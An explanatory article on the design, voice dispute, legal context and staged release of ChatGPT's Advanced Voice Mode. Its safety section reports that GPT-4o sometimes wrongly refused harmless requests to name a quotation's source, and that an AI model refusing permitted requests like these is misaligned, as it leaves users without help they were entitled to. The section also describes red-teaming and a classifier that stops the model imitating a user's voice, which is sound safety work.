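# The rollout of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode

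## How did Advanced Voice Mode work, and what was new about it?

Advanced Voice Mode is a feature of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, that lets people hold a spoken conversation with it. OpenAI demonstrated the feature on 13 May 2024 and promised it to subscribers within weeks. A dispute over a voice called Sky and a delay followed, and most subscribers had to wait until September. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the feature with a new system, GPT-Live, and it plans to retire the old mode on 11 December 2026. More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, in conversation or by dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

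The demonstration introduced GPT-4o, the model behind the feature (the "o" stands for "omni"). Presenters talked with it live and interrupted it. They asked it to change its tone of voice, sing, interpret between two languages, and answer questions about what a phone's camera was showing. That day, OpenAI released only text and image input and text output to the public, and held speech back for further work on safety and infrastructure (*Hello GPT‑4o*, 2024).

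ChatGPT's first voice feature, Standard Voice Mode, dated from September 2023 and already answered spoken questions in a synthetic voice. Advanced Voice Mode, introduced in 2024, changed how ChatGPT turned the user's speech into a reply.

### From three models to one

Standard Voice Mode was a cascaded system that ran three models in sequence. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second, a large language model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4), wrote an answer, and the third read the answer aloud. If a user sighed and said "Great, another Monday" with heavy irony while a child laughed in the next room, the transcript would contain only those three words. The language model would not receive the sigh, the ironic tone or the laughter, so it might easily respond as if the user were sincere.

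OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that GPT-4 could not directly observe tone, background noise or multiple speakers. Its answers also had to pass through text, so the system could not laugh, sing or express emotion.

A transcript can lose words as well as tone, and the language model then works from the faulty text. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested two modern cascaded systems by playing them the recorded lines of a haggling truck operator. In one line, the operator mentions eighteen thousand pesos and corrects it to eighteen thousand five hundred. The "five hundred" was missing from 20 of the 26 transcripts. In 12 calls, the reply showed which sum the language model had used, and in 11 of those the sum was wrong.

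GPT-4o is a native speech model, which means that a single model takes in audio and generates audio without using a transcript in between. OpenAI trained it "end to end" on text, images and audio. Training a neural network means comparing its output with a desired output and adjusting its internal numbers to shrink the difference. In a cascaded system, each model is trained separately, and the speech recogniser is rewarded only for correct words, so its training does not encourage it to preserve a sigh. End-to-end training adjusts every step from the incoming sound to the outgoing reply. Because the audio is not first reduced to text, the network can learn to pick up on an ironic tone when that tone calls for a different reply.

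This makes it possible for the extra information to survive but doesn't guarantee it. Some of it certainly did, including accent, which a transcript doesn't record. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company's report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards, describes how OpenAI trained the model to give hedged answers to questions about a speaker's accent, such as saying that the person sounds British.

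### Latency

OpenAI reported that latency in Standard Voice Mode, the time between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply, averaged 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. For GPT-4o, it reported an average of 320 milliseconds and a minimum of 232. By these averages, GPT-4o responded almost nine times as fast as the GPT-3.5 version and about seventeen times as fast as the GPT-4 version.

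OpenAI called this similar to human response time, and its system card cites a study in the journal PNAS for the comparison. That study, *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009), found that speakers of all ten languages it examined avoid both talking at once and leaving long silences. According to a later overview, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the study found a mean of 208 milliseconds between a yes-or-no question and its answer, with averages from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. GPT-4o's average is about one and a half times the human mean and shorter than the Danish one, so "similar" is fair. The comparison is weaker against a more recent study of 24 languages, which found an average gap of only 59 milliseconds, less than a fifth of GPT-4o's, according to the review *Human turn-taking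 development*.

To leave such short gaps, listeners must predict how a sentence will end and start planning their answer before it does. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reports that a speaker needs 600 milliseconds or more to prepare a new word, about three times the usual gap. Even a minimal response would take roughly 550 milliseconds if the listener waited for silence before reacting. Advanced Voice Mode did wait for silence, and OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether the 320 milliseconds include that wait.

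No independent measurement of the released feature's latency in milliseconds has turned up. The closest is *Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 2 hours and 36 minutes of conversation between six people and Advanced Voice Mode, recorded after its public release. Silences between one speaker and the other filled 15.2% of the recordings according to the paper's table, or 13.2% according to its text, compared with 32.4% for a cascaded system of small open models and 11.8% for Moshi, a 2024 model from the French laboratory Kyutai that can listen and speak at the same time. The paper counted 2.3 such silences per minute, which implies an average length of three and a half to four seconds, but this average combines the machine's delay with the time people took to think of something to say.

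The benchmark *τ-Voice* (2026) reports a reply time of 0.90 seconds for a voice agent that OpenAI offers to software developers. The agent is related to Advanced Voice Mode but is a different product.

Developers' latency figures can understate how long users wait. OpenAI published a figure of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, but when Popoca Moran and colleagues timed it from the listener's end through the API, the median wait was 2.4 seconds. The model's own timestamps did show 0.8 seconds. Most of the difference was a nearly constant 1.4 seconds for the audio to travel through the network and OpenAI's service and back. If OpenAI's 320-millisecond figure for GPT-4o also leaves out this delay, ChatGPT users waited longer than it suggests.

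### Turn-taking, and the change to GPT-Live

Advanced Voice Mode was turn-based, meaning it waited until the user seemed to have finished speaking before it replied. GPT-4o could not start on a reply until a separate, much smaller model, the turn detector, had judged the user's turn to be over. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani of OpenAI, 2026) describes the trade-off between guessing too soon, which cuts the user off, and guessing too late, which makes the response sluggish.

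The detector used silence to judge when the user had finished speaking. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) inferred this in *Everything Counts* from users' complaints and from OpenAI's technical documentation, which describes a setting for how many milliseconds of silence end a turn. OpenAI confirmed this in 2026, acknowledging that the detector could mistake a brief pause or a background noise for the end of a turn, making the model interrupt.

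Silence is a poor sign that someone has finished speaking, because people also pause mid-sentence. Levinson and Torreira cite a finding that these pauses are, on average, about 140 milliseconds longer than the gaps between speakers. No silence threshold can reliably separate the two. If the threshold is short, the system interrupts people who are only hesitating, but lengthening it delays replies and loses the speed that the native model had gained.

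The interruptions that looked so natural in the demonstration relied on a similarly crude mechanism. The system stopped talking when it detected speech, so a user could break in at any moment, but it would also stop for a backchannel such as "uh-huh", which only means "go on". Rudaz and colleagues analysed video from 2025 of people who had the mode running on a phone at home while they played cards or read the newspaper. Anything they said to each other might trigger a reply, and they changed how they talked because of this. OpenAI's agent for developers had an extreme form of the same weakness. In the *τ-Voice* tests, it responded to nearly every backchannel and to speech meant for somebody else.

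It is harder to establish how often the mode cut in at the wrong time. Arora and colleagues trained a judge model on recorded telephone calls between people and used it to assess each decision. When Advanced Voice Mode began to speak after a pause, its decision matched the judge model's in 84.8% of cases, so about one time in seven it spoke when a human listener would probably have waited. When it stayed silent and let the user continue, its decision matched in 71.6% of cases, compared with 52.8% for Moshi and 44.7% for the cascaded system. These percentages are rough because there were only six speakers, but they suggest that the mode handled pauses better than its contemporaries did, despite the complaints.

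GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, does not pass audio through a turn detector. It is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, compares the older arrangement to a walkie-talkie. Many times a second, GPT-Live chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks, or stay quiet while the user thinks. Other parts of ChatGPT, such as the on-screen transcript, still need separate messages, so a server later divides the continuous conversation into turns.

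OpenAI also separated conversation from harder reasoning. In Advanced Voice Mode, a single model had to do both at conversational speed. GPT-Live passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to another model, at launch GPT-5.5, and can keep the conversation going until the result arrives. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of correct answers rose from 45.3% to 84.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 0.7% to 75.2% on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web. Raters who held matched five-to-ten-minute conversations with the old and new systems preferred GPT-Live-1, the larger of GPT-Live's two versions, 75.7% of the time. At launch, GPT-Live could not work with live video, which had been part of the 2024 demonstration and remained available only in the older modes.

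There is less outside evidence on the full-duplex design, but it points the same way. Popoca Moran and colleagues simulated freight negotiations in which the caller said "ok" or "uh-huh" over the agent's speech. The two cascaded systems almost always stopped at these backchannels, and in 5 of 30 calls they mistook an "ok" for acceptance and recorded a deal. GPT-Live never did this in its 15 calls. It still fell silent at 20 of 29 backchannels, but it also paused at 13 of 29 comparable moments when nobody had spoken, so the backchannels may not have caused the silences.

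### Resemblance to human conversation

Advanced Voice Mode was a milestone in imitating the timing and expression of human conversation in a product with a mass audience. By OpenAI's figures, it cut the response delay from several seconds to roughly that of a human. It could also pick up meaning from the user's tone of voice and convey meaning through its own. But it did not reproduce the way two people manage a conversation together. In recordings by Arora and colleagues, the two voices overlapped for 0.2% of the time. The model hardly ever gave a backchannel (a listener's short response, such as "mm-hm"), and it sometimes talked for very long without yielding its turn.

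A voice system can speak quickly and expressively without passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human by its conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran a blind Turing test of speech. Volunteers in a recording studio talked with nine voice systems for 20 to 60 seconds, often after instructing the system to play a part, such as a taxi driver or the volunteer's mother, and not to reveal what it was. Visitors to an online game then listened to these recordings, mixed with conversations between people, and decided whether the second speaker was human. They judged GPT-4o to be human in 25.9% of English trials and 23.0% of Chinese ones, compared with 86.7% and 70.0% for real people. Only one system beat GPT-4o in English and none did in Chinese, but none of the nine reached 50%.

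Each system contributed just nine test recordings per language, and the researchers identify this one only as "GPT-4o". They also evened out the pauses between speakers, so the test covered voice and wording but not speed or turn-taking. Across the nine systems, raters scored memory and logic close to human level. The giveaways were regular rhythm, weak or misplaced stress, a lack of "ums" and audible breaths, flat emotion, and excessive enthusiasm for whatever the other person had said. In English, a text-to-speech program reading a prepared script passed for human in 37.8% of trials, more often than GPT-4o did, so sound quality alone does not explain the failure.

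## How did people react to the voice, and did it imitate Scarlett Johansson?

The public could not yet try Advanced Voice Mode in May 2024, so people first reacted to OpenAI's livestream and promotional videos. Admirers praised its speed and fluency. Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024) said the demonstration made Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant seem outdated, because the new voice answered faster, imitated emotion better and handled interruptions. The Daily Dot reported that other viewers were most impressed by how the model taught mathematics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it felt "like AI from the movies" (Business Today, *'The world has changed forever now'*, 2024).

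Altman also posted the single word "her" on X that day. In Spike Jonze's 2013 film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, a virtual assistant voiced by Scarlett Johansson. The columnist Roose (2024) summarised the film's plot in *Artificial intelligence's 'Her' era has just arrived* and remarked that he might as well be describing OpenAI's event. Gizmodo's *People Are Going to Fall in Love With the Flirty GPT-4 Omni* predicted that users would do what the film's hero did.

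Many critics objected to the voice's flirtatious manner. In one OpenAI video, the female voice complimented an employee on "rocking an OpenAI hoodie". In another, someone told it that it was amazing and it replied, "oh stop it, you're making me blush". Desi Lydic of the satirical programme *The Daily Show* said the voice was "clearly programmed to feed dudes' egos". *Scarlett Johansson says she's 'shocked, angered and in disbelief'* (Grantham-Philips, 2024) linked such complaints to a 2019 one from UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, about the "hardwired subservience" of female-voiced assistants, which stayed compliant even when users insulted them.

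Users' interruptions of the voice bothered people for opposite reasons. The designer Maggie Appleton, whom Business Insider India quoted alongside a disapproving Elon Musk, heard a flirtatious and "mildly condescending woman" whom users had to interrupt to speak. *Scarlett Johansson has a point* (2024), a CNN opinion column published by KTVZ, objected to men repeatedly talking over a female-sounding machine.

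BGR's *This Is The Dumbest GPT-4o Complaint I've Seen* defended OpenAI because users could pick another voice or ask for less emotion. That addresses users who dislike the voice, but not critics who ask why OpenAI chose to showcase this manner. The writer at 404 Media thought the alarm about AI girlfriends was overdone, since such products had existed for years without catastrophe, but also thought OpenAI knew exactly what it was doing with a "warm, demure" female voice.

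### Two accounts of Sky

The voice, called Sky, was one of five that had been available in Standard Voice Mode since September 2023, alongside Breeze, Cove, Ember and Juniper. OpenAI gave its account of the casting in *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). Its casting agency and casting directors issued a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team picked 14 actors, then narrowed the list further. OpenAI chose the final five, who recorded in San Francisco in June and July.

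On 11 September, Altman spoke with Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. She declined a week later through her agent. OpenAI released the five voices on 25 September. On 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration, Altman contacted her team to ask whether she would reconsider. Talks about her concerns began on 15 May, and OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May.

On the evening of 20 May, Johansson confirmed that she had refused the September offer, and said Altman had told her that her voice would be "comforting to people". She said the demonstration had left her "shocked, angered and in disbelief", because even her closest friends could not tell the difference. Altman answered the same night that Sky was not her voice and "was never intended to resemble hers". He apologised that OpenAI "didn't communicate better" but did not apologise for the voice itself.

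Johansson said the second approach came two days before the demonstration, while OpenAI said three. The difference matters little, because either date left hardly any time for an answer, and she said the system was out before the two sides could connect. The accounts also differ on the job itself. Johansson said Altman wanted her to voice ChatGPT 4.0, while OpenAI described the role as one additional voice among several. If Altman wanted her as the voice of the whole product, OpenAI had more reason to seek a substitute when she refused.

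OpenAI and Johansson also disagree about why the company withdrew Sky. OpenAI said it paused the voice "out of respect" for her concerns. Johansson said it did so "reluctantly" after her lawyers demanded that it "detail the exact process" behind the voice, according to Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice*. OpenAI's published chronology did not mention Altman's first approach to Johansson until 22 May, two days after she had made it public.

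### Was Johansson's voice used?

The ChatGPT voice Sky almost certainly did not imitate Scarlett Johansson. The best evidence comes from a Washington Post investigation, which The Spokesman-Review also ran as *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*. Documents, people involved in the casting and the agent of the actor behind Sky all indicated that OpenAI had hired the actor months before Altman contacted Johansson. The Post also listened to short recordings of the actor's first voice test, and her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. If she already sounded like that at her audition, OpenAI did not need Johansson's recordings to produce the voice.

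The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI itself supplied documents, the agent spoke anonymously to protect her client, and the Post compared the voices by ear. But the conclusion would be wrong only if the agent, the casting directors and the audition recordings were all misleading in the same way.

A technical comparison also found no match between Johansson's voice and Sky. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, a company that sells software for detecting deepfakes, reported the result in IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* and called it "very unlikely" that OpenAI had cloned her. He added that no such system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows what it trained on. GPT-4o's training audio could therefore have included a recording of Johansson, but that alone would not explain why one particular voice sounded like her.

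### Was the resemblance intended?

The case that OpenAI meant Sky to sound like Johansson rests mainly on what Altman said and did. He had called *Her* his favourite film about AI, he twice asked its star, Johansson, for her voice, and he posted the film's title on the day of the demonstration. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that OpenAI would have to explain why it contacted Johansson just before the launch if it had never wanted Sky to sound like her. Purvi Patel Albers of the law firm Haynes Boone said, "It's clear that was the voice they were going for."

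The casting process suggests that OpenAI did not set out to imitate Johansson. According to the flier, actors had to be non-union, sound between 25 and 45, and have "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices. Imitating Johansson was not among the requirements, and the agent said that OpenAI never mentioned her or the film to the actor. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, said that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, made the decisions alone, and that Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting. Murati told NPR, the American public radio network, that she did not know what Johansson sounded like until people compared her with Sky.

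Much of this testimony comes from OpenAI's own executives and staff. Someone could also have imitated Johansson without instructing the actor, by picking the voice closest to hers from the 400 auditions. NPR noted that nobody outside the company knew whether Altman had privately suggested Johansson as a model to the casting team.

Altman's conduct has more than one possible explanation. OpenAI had finished recording Sky before he first approached Johansson, so it did not hire Sky's actor to replace her after she refused. His offers show that he wanted Johansson's voice, but he may have wanted it because Sky did not already give him what he was after. His post may have been a boast about Sky's sound, or about having built the kind of machine imagined in *Her*. He plainly wanted people to think of the film, but it has not been proven that anyone at OpenAI set out to copy its leading voice.

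The evidence also has a gap between 2023 and 2024. The casting records show where Sky's basic sound came from. In the demonstration, Sky ran on GPT-4o, which could laugh, tease and add drama on request, and OpenAI disclosed that the actors had done further work for the new model. The casting records don't show how OpenAI arrived at that flirtatious manner, which was much of what reminded people of Samantha.

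### Do the voices sound alike?

NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to measure how closely Sky resembled Johansson. Researchers led by the computer scientist Visar Berisha used several AI models to compare Sky's voice from the May demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98% of the others, according to Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*. Roughly a dozen actresses were therefore as close or closer, and Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored higher than Johansson.

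The laboratory also found that Sky's voice was slightly higher and a little less breathy than Johansson's. It was more expressive than Johansson's voice in *Her*, and far more expressive than her ordinary speech. The estimated length of the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages, which shape much of a voice's tone) was identical, though many people share the same length. Berisha concluded that the voices are "similar but likely not identical".

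The 98% figure is good evidence that listeners were not imagining the likeness. They had named Johansson before the test, and an actress chosen at random would have had only about a one in fifty chance of ranking so high. But the figure is weak evidence of intent, because a resemblance this strong can arise by accident. Hathaway and Russell both came out closer to the voice than Johansson in many of the comparisons, and nobody suspects OpenAI of imitating them.

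DeepMedia's negative result doesn't contradict this, because its software tested whether two recordings came from the same person, while the Arizona researchers ranked how similar different people's voices were. Software like DeepMedia's might correctly find that recordings of two sisters came from different people, even if their voices scored as very similar in a ranking like Arizona's.

People who knew the voices disagreed about the resemblance, and all of them had a stake in the dispute. Johansson's friends thought the voice sounded like hers. The actor behind Sky said that nobody who knew her well had ever compared her to Johansson. Jang agreed that both voices were breathy and husky but thought they were otherwise nothing alike. Context probably strengthened the impression, since viewers heard a warm, joking AI assistant just as its maker was alluding to a film about one. A blind test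 could have removed that context by playing short clips to people who had not been told what they were hearing and asking them to name the speaker, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Soundalikes in American law

In the United States, imitating a voice can be unlawful even if nobody copies a recording. Copyright protects recordings but not the sound of a person's voice. Performers rely instead on the right of publicity, a right under state law to control the commercial use of their identity.

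The leading case on voice imitation is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford wanted the singer Bette Midler for a television commercial, but she declined. Its advertising agency then hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound like Midler's record. The agency had permission to use the song, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, still ruled for Midler. In Android Authority, the lawyer Christian Mammen summarised the holding as allowing a celebrity with a distinctive voice to recover damages from someone who uses an impersonator to suggest that the celebrity is speaking in an advertisement or endorses the product. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same court upheld an award of more than $2 million to the singer Tom Waits after a performer imitated his gravelly voice in a radio commercial for Doritos.

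Mitch Glazier, who heads the recording industry's trade association, saw a parallel with Midler's case and thought Johansson might have a strong case. In both disputes, a company asked a star to provide her voice, she declined, and the company used a voice that people took for hers.

Unlike Ford's agency, which hired its singer because Midler had refused, OpenAI had recorded Sky before it asked Johansson. The singers in the earlier cases deliberately imitated someone, while the available evidence suggests that Sky's actor used her normal voice. The earlier cases also concerned advertisements, whereas Sky was part of the product, though OpenAI used it in a promotional event and Altman's post linked it to Johansson's best-known voice role. Humphrey pointed out that a jury would also have had to decide whether listeners could identify Sky as Johansson.

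Lawyers disagreed about how much intent would matter. The *Midler* ruling concerned deliberate imitation, but techyes' *Lawyers say OpenAI could be in real trouble with Scarlett Johansson* reported that OpenAI might face legal consequences whether or not it had meant to copy Johansson. Under a rule that strict, the actor behind Sky could lose the right to sell her natural voice because someone more famous sounds like her.

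Johansson very probably never sued OpenAI, since no report of a court complaint has emerged. The Shortcut ran the headline *Scarlett Johansson is suing OpenAI*, but her statement mentioned only letters from her lawyers. TechRadar's *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked* retold the story in August 2026, and its account ended with two such letters and the removal of Sky.

### The law in late 2026

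In her statement, Johansson called for legislation to protect people's voices and likenesses. As of early December 2026, there is still no general federal right to such protection. The main proposal, the NO FAKES Act, has returned four times in about three years, counting a first draft in 2023, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Senators introduced the current version on 20 May 2026, two years to the day after Johansson's statement. OpenAI supports the bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as saying the company is "all in".

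The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, as Blackburn announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September she tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. He feared that it could cover satire, or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill already exempted satire and parody. On 21 November Bryan Lourd, the head of Creative Artists Agency, was still urging Congress to act, according to Galindo's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (2026).

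The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) might not cover a case like Sky, even if it passes. As introduced, it defines a digital replica as a new, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. The definition doesn't require a copied recording, so a soundalike could arguably qualify. But a company in OpenAI's position would be liable only if it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it was using an unauthorised replica. OpenAI could reply that the voice belonged to a woman it had hired, so the bill would work best against outright cloning.

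The act would override future state laws on digital replicas, but not statutes or court-made rights that existed on 2 January 2025, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects a recognisable voice even when the sound is a simulation, would probably survive for that reason, according to Byte Back (2026). New York's newer law on "synthetic performers" covers only visual or audiovisual performances by figures who do not resemble any identifiable performer, so it would not apply to an audio-only voice like Sky. California passed two laws on digital replicas in September 2024, one on performers' contracts and one on performers who have died. Neither covers a living star who says a company hired someone who sounds like her. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, she would still have to rely mainly on *Midler* and *Waits*.

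## Why did the release take until September 2024, and what was released?

In May 2024, many ChatGPT users thought they already had the voice mode OpenAI had demonstrated. On the day of the demonstration, OpenAI had given subscribers GPT-4o, but only for text and images. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, explained that people saw "4o" at the top of the app, tapped the headphone icon and assumed they were talking to the new system. They were actually using the older Standard Voice Mode, with GPT-4o writing the replies. Willison thought the older mode impressive but "nothing like as good" as the demonstration. On 16 May, OpenAI added a notice to its iPhone app explaining that the new mode would reach ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan, as an alpha (an early test release) "in the coming weeks".

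### The delay

OpenAI had meant to open the alpha to a small group of Plus subscribers in late June, but on 25 June it announced that it needed another month. In the statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, OpenAI said it was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", working on the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time. Capacity matters more for speech than for text because readers tolerate a slow answer, while a pause of several seconds would have removed the new mode's main advantage over the old one. OpenAI planned to give all Plus subscribers access in the autumn and put video and screen sharing on a separate timetable.

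The statement did not mention the dispute over Sky. VentureBeat mentioned it as background, in a list of the company's critics, but did not call it a cause of the delay. *OpenAI finally rolls out ChatGPT’s voice assistant to paid users* (van der Watt, 2024) linked the controversy to the delay, saying it "likely didn't help either", but gave no evidence.

OpenAI's stated reasons are credible because they predate the dispute. On 13 May, a week before Johansson's statement, the company said it still had to finish work on infrastructure, usability and safety before releasing audio. The dispute may have made OpenAI more cautious, but its stated reasons can explain the delay on their own.

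The testing schedule also fits OpenAI's account. People outside the company were still testing the model in late June, when the alpha was supposed to open. If OpenAI had kept to its plan, it would have had almost no time to act on their last findings.

### Red teaming

OpenAI described this testing in the GPT-4o system card, which it published on 8 August, nine days after the alpha opened. More than 100 outsiders took part in red teaming, which means that they deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Between them they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. According to OpenAI, they worked in four phases from early March:

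- Ten people tested early versions of the model, one question and answer at a time.
- Thirty people tested versions with the first safeguards. They could also show the model images and hold longer conversations.
- Sixty-five people tested improved safeguards.
- Sixty-five people tested near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app, using both speech and video.

OpenAI turned the problems they found into repeatable tests. It also reused its existing written safety tests by having Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser, read them aloud to GPT-4o. In most cases it scored only the words of the reply. On these tests, GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests carried over from text to speech, with 99% of its written answers and 100% of its spoken ones safe.

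The near-perfect scores, though, came from tests in which a synthetic voice read out clear requests, an easier case than a user speaking in a car or a busy kitchen. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests might miss the effects of background noise, unusual intonation or several people talking at once. It had also seen anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions made the model's safeguards less reliable.

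OpenAI also tested whether the model treated speakers differently, comparing its own preset voices with 27 recorded voices of English speakers from many countries. Scores on knowledge and common-sense questions were slightly, but not significantly, lower for the recorded voices, and the model's refusals did not vary with the speaker. The test did not cover accents in other languages.

### Speaking in the user's voice

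OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, on rare occasions, began speaking in a voice like the user's. In one published recording, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice similar to that of the red teamer testing it.

A cascaded system could hardly make this mistake, because its text-to-speech model never receives the user's voice. GPT-4o, which OpenAI calls an "autoregressive omni model", builds its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, including the user's voice in a spoken conversation. If the model misidentifies whose turn it is, it can continue in the user's voice. That probably happened in at least some cases, since OpenAI linked several of them to very short, often inaudible messages, which the app recorded when someone coughed or used the mode hands-free in a noisy car.

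OpenAI dealt with the fault in two steps, first training the model to keep to one voice. The hidden instructions at the start of each conversation included a sample of the chosen preset voice, and OpenAI trained the model to match example replies spoken in that voice. This made deviations less likely but did not eliminate them.

OpenAI then added an output classifier, a separate model that compared the voice in the outgoing audio with the chosen preset while GPT-4o was still generating the reply. If the two didn't match, the system blocked the audio and ended the conversation. The classifier also guarded against deliberate misuse, such as a fraudster who plays a recording of someone and asks the model to imitate their voice.

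OpenAI reported that this classifier had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 in English. Recall is the share of real deviations that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. If the voice strayed in 100 test conversations, the classifier would stop all 100. It would also stop about four conversations in which nothing was wrong, since 100 correct alarms out of 104 is about 96%.

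The classifier may still miss some deviations from the preset voice in use, despite its perfect recall on OpenAI's internal test. The test set contained OpenAI's other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and "an assortment of human samples". OpenAI did not publish the number of samples. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a classifier that misses nothing in 300 samples could still have a true miss rate of up to 1%. OpenAI also counted only "meaningful" deviations, so the result depends on how it defined that term. The hardest case is a user who already sounds much like the preset voice, and the human samples may include few such people.

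Precision is even harder to carry over to real use, because it depends on how common the fault is. If OpenAI's test contained equal numbers of faulty and normal conversations, a precision of 0.96 would mean about four false alarms per 100 normal conversations. If only one real conversation in 10,000 went wrong, the same classifier would wrongly cut off roughly 400 people for every deviation it caught. OpenAI did not publish the real proportions, so the actual figure may have been far lower. It acknowledged that its system ended more conversations than necessary in languages other than English, where precision was 0.95.

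OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal. This is plausible, since a failure would have to get past both the training and the classifier, but nobody outside the company could repeat the tests on which OpenAI based its conclusion.

### Other restrictions

Because GPT-4o processes audio, it could also identify people by their voices. OpenAI trained it to refuse requests to do so, and the share of correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. The model was still supposed to name the source of a famous quotation, such as Abraham Lincoln for "four score and seven years ago". It did so in 83% of cases, up from 70%, so it still wrongly refused some harmless requests.

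OpenAI also restricted guesses about a speaker's traits. The model was supposed to refuse questions that can't be answered from a voice, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and to hedge on those that might be, such as where an accent comes from. It handled such requests correctly 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the early version.

To avoid reproducing copyrighted songs, OpenAI built filters that detected and blocked music in the model's output. For the alpha, it also told the model not to sing at all, although singing had been part of the May demonstration.

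To prevent erotic and violent speech, OpenAI transcribed what the user said, ran its existing text filter over the transcript and blocked the reply if the filter found a request for either. Like the cascaded system, the filter used only a transcript. OpenAI said it had not designed these safeguards for non-verbal sounds such as moans, screams or gunshots, though it had some evidence that the model tended to refuse requests for sound effects.

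### The persuasion study

OpenAI also tested whether a fluent artificial voice could change people's political opinions. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe. Participants either listened to a recording of GPT-4o or a human, or had a conversation with one of them. OpenAI then measured how much their hypothetical party preferences had changed.

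| | GPT-4o | Human | GPT-4o's effect as a share of the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, immediately | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% |
| Recording, immediately | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% |
| Conversation, one week later | 0.82% | 1.78% | |
| Recording, one week later | −0.72% | 1.19% | |

GPT-4o was less persuasive than a person in both formats. After a week, its effect had almost disappeared, and the human effects had mostly faded too. OpenAI rated the voice as low risk, using thresholds it had set in advance. It rated GPT-4o's written persuasion just above the threshold for medium risk, because the model's articles and chatbots beat professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons.

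The study's results are reassuring about a single political conversation but less informative about persuasion on a large scale. An effect 65% as large as a human's could add up to a great deal across the millions of AI conversations a company can run at once. The study also did not test what happens when someone talks to the same voice every day for months.

### From the alpha to general release

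The alpha opened to a small group of Plus subscribers on 30 July 2024, about a month later than first planned. The wider release began on 24 September, more than four months after the demonstration, and reached Plus and Team subscribers over several days. OpenAI added five voices (Arbor, Maple, Sol, Spruce and Vale) to the four that remained after Sky's removal. Users could now give the mode standing instructions and have it remember things between conversations. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had used what it learned in the alpha to improve accents in popular foreign languages and make conversation faster and smoother.

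Subscribers in much of Europe had to wait. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* lists the excluded places as the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. No documented reason for the exclusion has been found, but EU law alone would not explain it, because the United Kingdom and Switzerland are outside the EU.

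In October, OpenAI extended the mode to Enterprise and Edu customers worldwide and gave free users a preview, but Plus and free users in the EU still had no access (Fla, 2024, *Advanced Voice features roll out for ChatGPT users*). The mode came to the ChatGPT website on 19 November. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe that release as open to all paid users and name no excluded countries, which suggests that European subscribers had access by then.

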